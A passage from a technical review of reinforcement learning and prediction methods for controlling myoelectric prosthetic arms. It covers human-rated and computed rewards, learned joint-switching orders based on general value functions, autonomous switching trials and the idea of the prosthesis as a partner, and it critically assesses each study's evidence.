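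The ratings account for only part of the improvement from 43 to 98 per cent, because the automated reward alone also produced controllers that beat the conventional one. But from the second session on, controllers with human ratings did significantly better in training than those without. This is the best evidence among these studies that human judgement can improve an arm controller. However, the procedure took about five hours per person, and the automated reward needed the exact position of the target, which a user at home could not easily supply.

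To examine the warning about inconsistency, Jagodnik and colleagues also had every participant rate the same 50 recorded reaches ten times. They found almost no correlation (0.03) between how consistent people were and how well their controllers learned, and concluded that this kind of learner does not seem sensitive to inconsistent rewards. It would be rash to rely on that conclusion, because a study with ten trainers could detect only a strong relation, and the automated reward kept every controller on course whatever its trainer did.

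### Rewards computed from what the user does

In thesis work published with Pilarski in 2017, Vasan replaced the user's judgments with a reward based on the difference between the robot's joint angles and those the user had demonstrated with the other arm, so the learner received a reward at every step and didn't have to allow for the user's reaction time.

Three able-bodied people first made the same movement with both arms for at least five minutes. As they bent the elbow, they flexed and turned the wrist and closed the hand, then reversed this as they straightened the elbow. The robot arm then practised on the recording for 45 minutes without them, which a prosthesis could do overnight. Afterwards, each person controlled the robot's elbow with their upper-arm muscles while the learned policy moved the wrist and hand to match. The joints stayed within their target regions for most of the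 test. When Vasan tried a stored policy a week later, it still followed the movement but overshot in places, which he attributed partly to changes in the sensors' position and signal strength.

He also tested the method with one man who had lost an arm above the elbow. The controller learned to turn the wrist and to open and close the hand, but not to bend the wrist. The man's demonstrations of that movement were noisy and had no clearly repeating pattern.

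Demonstration takes less of the user's attention than pressing keys, but it requires a working arm on the other side and a movement that arm can show. Vasan suggests that a therapist could demonstrate for people who have lost both arms. In these tests, each elbow angle was paired with one position of the wrist and hand, so the tests don't show whether a user could, for example, bend the elbow while keeping the hand open.

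Computed rewards are common in this field. *Context-informed incremental learning improves both the performance and resilience of myoelectric control* (2024) describes one system that based its reward on the difference between predicted and measured joint angles, and another that rewarded correct predictions in recordings where on-screen prompts had shown the user which gesture to make.

In a more recent study, people did use the controller live. In *Fine-tuning Myoelectric Control through Reinforcement Learning in a Game Environment* (2024; journal version January 2026), Freitag, Zbinden and colleagues had 15 able-bodied people play a game modelled on *Guitar Hero*, making finger movements in time with a song. A conventionally trained classifier translated their muscle signals into movements. The game gave +1 for each correct movement, 0 for correctly detected rest and −1 for anything else,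 and an actor-critic method improved the classifier between songs.

After eight rounds, 78 per cent of decisions during play were exactly correct, compared with 36 per cent when the same people played again with the original classifier. This comparison allows for the fact that the players had also become better at the game. In a separate test without the game, 60 per cent of decisions were exactly correct with the improved classifier and 43 per cent with the original. One participant's controller got worse. Freitag and colleagues could not separate the benefit of the reinforcement learning from that of the more lifelike data collected in the game.

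The game calculated the reward without asking the players to judge the controller. It used the movement the song called for, on the assumption that the player was trying to make it, so it could also calculate the reward for movements the classifier had not chosen. In everyday use, the arm has no song to check against, and the controller has to infer what the user intends.

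## Learning from the user's switching between joints

A user who switches from the elbow to the hand and then closes the hand has revealed which joint they wanted, and when, without rating anything. In their AAAI paper, Pilarski and Sutton argued that a machine could learn from such everyday signals. They sorted the ways of directing a learning machine along three dimensions:

- Explicitness is how much a signal spells out. Simple approval or disapproval is at one end, and a demonstration of the right movement is at the other.
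- Bandwidth is how much information the person sends, which depends on how often they signal, over how many channels and in how much detail.
- Immediacy is how close in time the signal is to the machine's action. A key press during a movement is immediate, a critique afterwards is less so, and a reward formula written in advance is not immediate at all.

A prosthesis and its user interact in real time, so Pilarski and Sutton set immediacy aside and charted earlier research along the other two dimensions. In one corner of the chart the machine runs without human direction, and in the opposite corner the human controls everything. Most of the research fell near reward or near instruction, with little in between. They positioned the studies by judgement rather than measurement, so the chart doesn't prove their argument that researchers had neglected the middle.

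Pilarski and his colleagues proposed human-prompted switching, for machines with more functions than a user can control at once. The user signals the machine to change function, and the machine learns from those signals. Suppose the arm suggests the hand as the next joint to control. If the user closes the hand, the suggestion was right. If the user switches again and bends the elbow, the suggestion was wrong, and the user has shown that the elbow was the correct choice. Pressing the disapproval key in the 2011 work did not identify the correct choice. Human-prompted switching requires no separate training sessions, and the user has to switch less often as the suggestions improve.

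Pilarski and Sutton illustrated this with an imaginary semi-automatic gearbox. The car changes gear automatically based on its speed and engine revs, but the driver can force a change with a button on the steering wheel. The driver presses it when the car waits too long or picks a bad gear, and each press adjusts the car's later behaviour. After a while the driver rarely needs the button. On icy roads in the car's first winter, the driver can go back to pressing it as often as necessary.

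The gearbox switches functions without a prompt from the user. A more cautious design would switch only when prompted, and would choose only which function comes next. If it chose wrong, the user would just have to switch again, whereas the gearbox can change joints while the user is still busy with the current one.

In both cases, smooth use counts as approval, so the user doesn't have to give feedback. But if a driver puts up with a slightly wrong gear, the car learns to choose it again.

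### Four predictions and no reward

The learner in the BioRob study predicted how much each of four joints would move over the next few seconds and used the predictions to set the order in which the user switched between joints.

Each prediction was a general value function, a learned estimate of the discounted future sum of any chosen signal. Sutton and several colleagues, Pilarski among them, had introduced the idea in 2011. Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents*, give a definition that amounts to:

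v(s) = E[Cₜ₊₁ + γCₜ₊₂ + γ²Cₜ₊₃ + … | Sₜ = s]

E stands for the expected value, given that the present state is s, and C is the signal to predict. If C is the reward, this is the ordinary value function that a critic learns. Pilarski and colleagues instead gave each joint j a signal rⱼ that was 1 while the joint was moving and 0 while it was still. Every 20 milliseconds, the learner updated each joint's weights:

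δⱼ = rⱼ + γ wⱼ · x′ − wⱼ · x

eⱼ ← min(λeⱼ + x, 1)

wⱼ ← wⱼ + αδⱼeⱼ

This update is the same as the 2011 critic's, except that it uses movement in place of reward and caps each entry of the eligibility trace at 1. The cap keeps a feature that stays on for a long time from building up excessive credit. The prediction for joint j is wⱼ · x.

The method comes from reinforcement learning, but the human gives no reward. The learner predicts joint movement, such as the elbow's, without treating it as good or bad, and its only output is four numbers. It has no actor and sends no commands to the motors, so the user still controls every movement.

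With γ = 0.992, movement 2.5 seconds ahead counts for about 37 per cent as much as movement now. The traces lasted much longer than in 2011. With λ = 0.999, an entry still has 37 per cent of its strength after 20 seconds, so a movement can affect the predictions for states that came well before it.

The learner received 32 signals, including joint angles, motor speeds and loads, grip force, muscle signals, and which joint the user was controlling. A single grid over all of them, with six intervals per signal, would need 6³² cells, or about 8 × 10²⁴. The researchers used 28 smaller grids instead. Each combined the four joint angles with one of the other 28 signals, and they laid down six shifted copies of each:

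28 × 6 × 6⁵ + 1 = 1,306,369

Only 169 of these features were active at a time, and an ordinary laptop finished each round of calculations in 1 to 5 milliseconds. The drawback was that no grid combined two of the other signals, such as grip force and motor speed, so the learner could only add up their separate effects for a given arm posture.

When the user finished a movement, the system moved the joint with the highest prediction to the top of the switching order and the joint they had just used to the bottom.

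This ranking can put a later joint ahead of the next one, because a long movement adds more to the sum than a short one. Suppose the user will move the wrist for half a second, starting in 1.5 seconds, and then the elbow for two seconds, starting in 3 seconds. Perfect predictions would be about 12 for the wrist and 21 for the elbow, so the elbow would rank first even though the user wants the wrist next. Pilarski and colleagues did not discuss this case. A smaller γ would favour the earlier movement, but would also shorten how far ahead the learner can predict.

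### Ten trials of moving balls

One able-bodied person controlled the Alberta group's table-mounted training arm, which had a working hand, wrist, elbow and shoulder. Two muscle signals from the left forearm set the speed of the current joint, and tensing a muscle in the right forearm switched to the next joint in a fixed cycle. A chime and a visual cue confirmed each switch. The task was a variant of box and blocks, a standard clinical test of dexterity, in which the person moved five balls over a barrier from one side of a box to the other as quickly as possible.

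The person completed ten trials of about two minutes each. Pilarski and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation. They trained the learner on nine of the recordings and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until each recording had served once as the test. All ten trials came from the same person doing the same task, so the results give little evidence of how well the learner would work for other users or tasks.

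The recordings contained 386 changes of joint. In 70 per cent of them, the learner had ranked first the joint that the person used next, a figure 23 per cent higher than for the fixed order designed by an expert. The person did not always work in the same sequence, sometimes dropping a ball or approaching one with the elbow instead of the wrist, but the predictions could adjust.

To estimate how much time this would save, the researchers measured how long the person took to change joints. The average was 1.09 seconds with one switch, 1.75 with two and 2.21 with three. The published averages imply that the learner ranked the right joint second in about 23 per cent of cases and third in about 7 per cent, which gives:

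0.70 × 1.09 + 0.23 × 1.75 + 0.07 × 2.21 ≈ 1.32 seconds

| Switching order | Expected time per change of joint |
|---|---|
| Expert's fixed order | 1.57 s |
| Best fixed order, found afterwards | 1.55 s |
| Learned order | 1.32 s |
| Right joint always first | 1.09 s |

The best fixed order is a demanding comparison because the researchers picked it in hindsight. The learned order was 0.23 seconds faster per change. Over 386 changes, that saves about 1.5 minutes, or 14.3 per cent of the 10.4 minutes spent switching and 7.2 per cent of the 20.7-minute task.

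Even if the predictions had always put the right joint first, the person would still have needed 386 × 1.09 seconds, or about seven minutes, to switch, which is a third of the task time. Pilarski and Sutton concluded that the arm would have to start switching by itself to save most of that switching time.

The study's main weakness is that nobody used the learned order. The user worked with the fixed cycle throughout, and the researchers calculated afterwards what the new order would have saved. Pilarski and Sutton write in the AAAI paper as if the user had accepted or corrected the suggestions, but the user never received any. The learner worked from a record of ordinary arm use.

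The calculation also assumes that a switch takes the same time whether the order is fixed or changing. Someone who has memorised a fixed order can switch three times in a row without looking, but with a changing order they have to check which joint is selected after each switch. Pilarski and colleagues recognised that users could no longer memorise the order and would need feedback, such as sound or vibration.

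### Predictions for an amputee

In the IFESS study, the group tried the same kind of learner on an amputee's signals. The participant was a 20-year-old man who had lost his left arm above the elbow in an accident at work. His targeted reinnervation surgery had included sensory nerves, so touching certain places on his upper arm felt like touching his missing fingers. While he operated the training arm, a small motor pressed on this skin to convey the force of the robot's grip.

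After three passes through the training data, the predictions of grip force rose two to three seconds before the force did. Pilarski and colleagues found that predictions of muscle signals in able-bodied participants rose 0.5 to 2 seconds before the signals did. The learner made accurate predictions with only 16 minutes of data and needed few changes between the two groups or types of signal.

The lead times are less impressive than they may seem, because a discounted sum over the next few seconds rises before any predictable event. Their length depends partly on the γ the researchers choose. The researchers also published no error figures for the amputee, and the predictions did not affect the arm's behaviour. The result makes it plausible that the switching method would work with an amputee's signals, but testing this would require someone to use the method.

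### The changing order in live use

Edwards, Dawson and colleagues ran that test in *Application of real-time machine learning to myoelectric prosthesis control* (2016). They compared a changing order, which they called adaptive switching, with a fixed order, first in a simple task and then in the ball task. Edwards's master's thesis, *Adaptive and Autonomous Switching* (2016), describes the experiments in more detail.

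Two people did the simple task, which was to open and close the robot's hand on one side of a table, turn the shoulder, wave the wrist on the other side, and turn back. One had lost an arm above the elbow and had never used myoelectric control. The other was able-bodied and had some experience with it. Each did three trials of three minutes with each order, alternating between the orders, while a synthesised voice named the selected joint after every switch. The learner started every trial with no information about the person or the task.

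After the first several changes of joint, one switch was usually enough. Both people saved about 20 seconds per trial on average, or 11 per cent of the total time. This was an easy test, because the position of the shoulder largely determined which joint the person needed. As Edwards notes, an engineer could have programmed suitable joint orders by hand. But the system learned the order without hand programming, and the amputee benefited from it within minutes.

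Three able-bodied people then did the ball task with a newer robot arm that had five joints. In each trial they moved all five balls across the barrier five times, and each person did three trials with each order. The table gives averages per trial. The seconds per switch are calculated from the other two columns.

| Person and order | Switches | Minutes spent switching | Seconds per switch |
|---|---|---|---|
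| Experienced user, fixed | 463 | 6.5 | 0.84 |
| Experienced user, adaptive | 337 | 4.9 | 0.87 |
| First beginner, fixed | 528 | 11.0 | 1.25 |
| First beginner, adaptive | 359 | 9.8 | 1.64 |
| Second beginner, fixed | 503 | 10.5 | 1.25 |
| Second beginner, adaptive | 369 | 10.5 | 1.71 |

All three participants needed 27 to 32 per cent fewer switches, but only the experienced user saved time in proportion. The beginners took over 30 per cent longer per switch with the changing order, and for one of them this cancelled out the saving. The 2012 calculation did not include this extra time. One participant reported pausing after each switch to check whether the choice was right, while the experienced user said they trusted the system more.

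Edwards expected beginners to catch up with practice. The later rounds partly support this, as all three people were faster with the changing order. By the fifth round they needed about half as many switches as with the fixed order, and the experienced user saved more than 30 seconds, or 20 per cent of the round. But the study compared only five people across the two tasks, and the arm stood on a table, so nobody wore it or used it for a day's mixture of activities. Edwards suggests that a prosthesis might keep to a fixed order in unfamiliar situations until its predictions are good enough, but how to decide when they are good enough remains an open question.

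### When the arm switches by itself

In 2012, Pilarski and Sutton thought it would be "straightforward" to let the arm take over some of the switching. Edwards, Hebert and Pilarski built such a system in *Machine Learning and Unlearning to Autonomously Switch Between the Functions* (2016). Their learner predicted whether the user would accept a switch at that moment. It received a signal of 1 if the user moved the new joint after a switch and 0 if they went back to the old one. The arm switched whenever the prediction exceeded 0.3. Unlike in the BioRob study, the user's responses to the machine's own choices trained the learner.

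In a simple task, the arm began to switch joints by itself at a position after visiting it four times. The researchers then changed the task so that the user no longer wanted the switch on one side. After the user reversed the switch three times, the arm stopped making it.

A second able-bodied person tried the system with and without a warning vibration on the forearm, which grew stronger as the prediction rose. In a typical three-minute trial, the arm switched by itself 12 times with the warning and once without it. Without the warning, the person was often unsure whether the arm was about to switch and made more mistakes. The warning reduced the number of manual switches, but the time spent switching was about the same as with adaptive switching alone.

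In the harder ball task, the experimenter, an expert user, often needed fewer than five manual switches per round, compared with at least 35 when the arm only made suggestions. One of the two other participants also needed fewer manual switches, but the second did not. Both participants said the arm sometimes switched joints unexpectedly. It had learned to switch whenever the hand stopped in line with a ball, but people also stopped there to make small adjustments. Getting back to the original joint could then take four more switches.

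These trials also showed a problem with treating use as approval. The arm sometimes switched joints just as the user started to move again. The user then moved the wrong joint by accident, and the learner recorded this as acceptance. Edwards proposed a short delay after each automatic switch, during which movement would not count as approval.

Edwards observed that expert users were more likely to accept the first joint offered, even if they would originally have chosen another. This often makes the task faster, and Edwards regarded it as useful mutual adaptation. But it also means the system may be learning which joints users will accept as well as which they prefer.

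### From trainer to partner

In the 2012 proposal, the arm learned from how people used it, without the deliberate training that the 2011 work required. This removed an extra task that people found hard to combine with controlling a robot. But as the beginners' pauses show, users still had to pay attention to the machine, now to check its choices.

The group then began to describe the prosthesis as a partner. In *Prosthetic Devices as Goal-Seeking Agents*, Pilarski, Sutton and Mathewson (2015) described the device as an agent that pursues goals. In *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents*, Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues (2017) hypothesized that artificial arms "can and should be viewed as agents" if they are to collaborate well with their users. Communicative capital is a resource for communication that person and machine build together. *Communicative capital* (2022) counts adaptive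 switching as an example, because the machine gradually learns how and when its user will change joints.

The word "agent" fits the switching systems only loosely. The 2011 controller pursued a goal, since it chose its movements to gain reward, but the 2012 learner only made predictions, and even the arm that switched joints by itself followed a fixed rule based on a prediction. A prosthesis that pursued goals in the full sense would again need a reward, which the switching studies do not supply, although a user's corrections could be turned into one.

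The idea of a partnership draws attention to how a person responds to a machine that is still learning, which the early studies barely examined. Brenneis, Pilarski and colleagues explored this in a virtual-reality game. A cold wind arrived roughly every 20 seconds, and the player had to leave a warm spot before it came. A learner predicted the wind and warned the player by vibration. When the wind came at regular intervals, one version of the learner gave useful warnings after the second gust, and another only after the sixth or seventh. The player nearly always waited for the faster learner's warning, but often left before the slower one's.

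This suggests that early mistakes can discourage people from relying on a system even after it has improved, which would be a particular problem for a prosthesis that starts with no knowledge of its user. But the evidence is very thin. The only player was a member of the research team, and Brenneis and colleagues caution that the timing of movements alone cannot show how much the player relied on the warnings.
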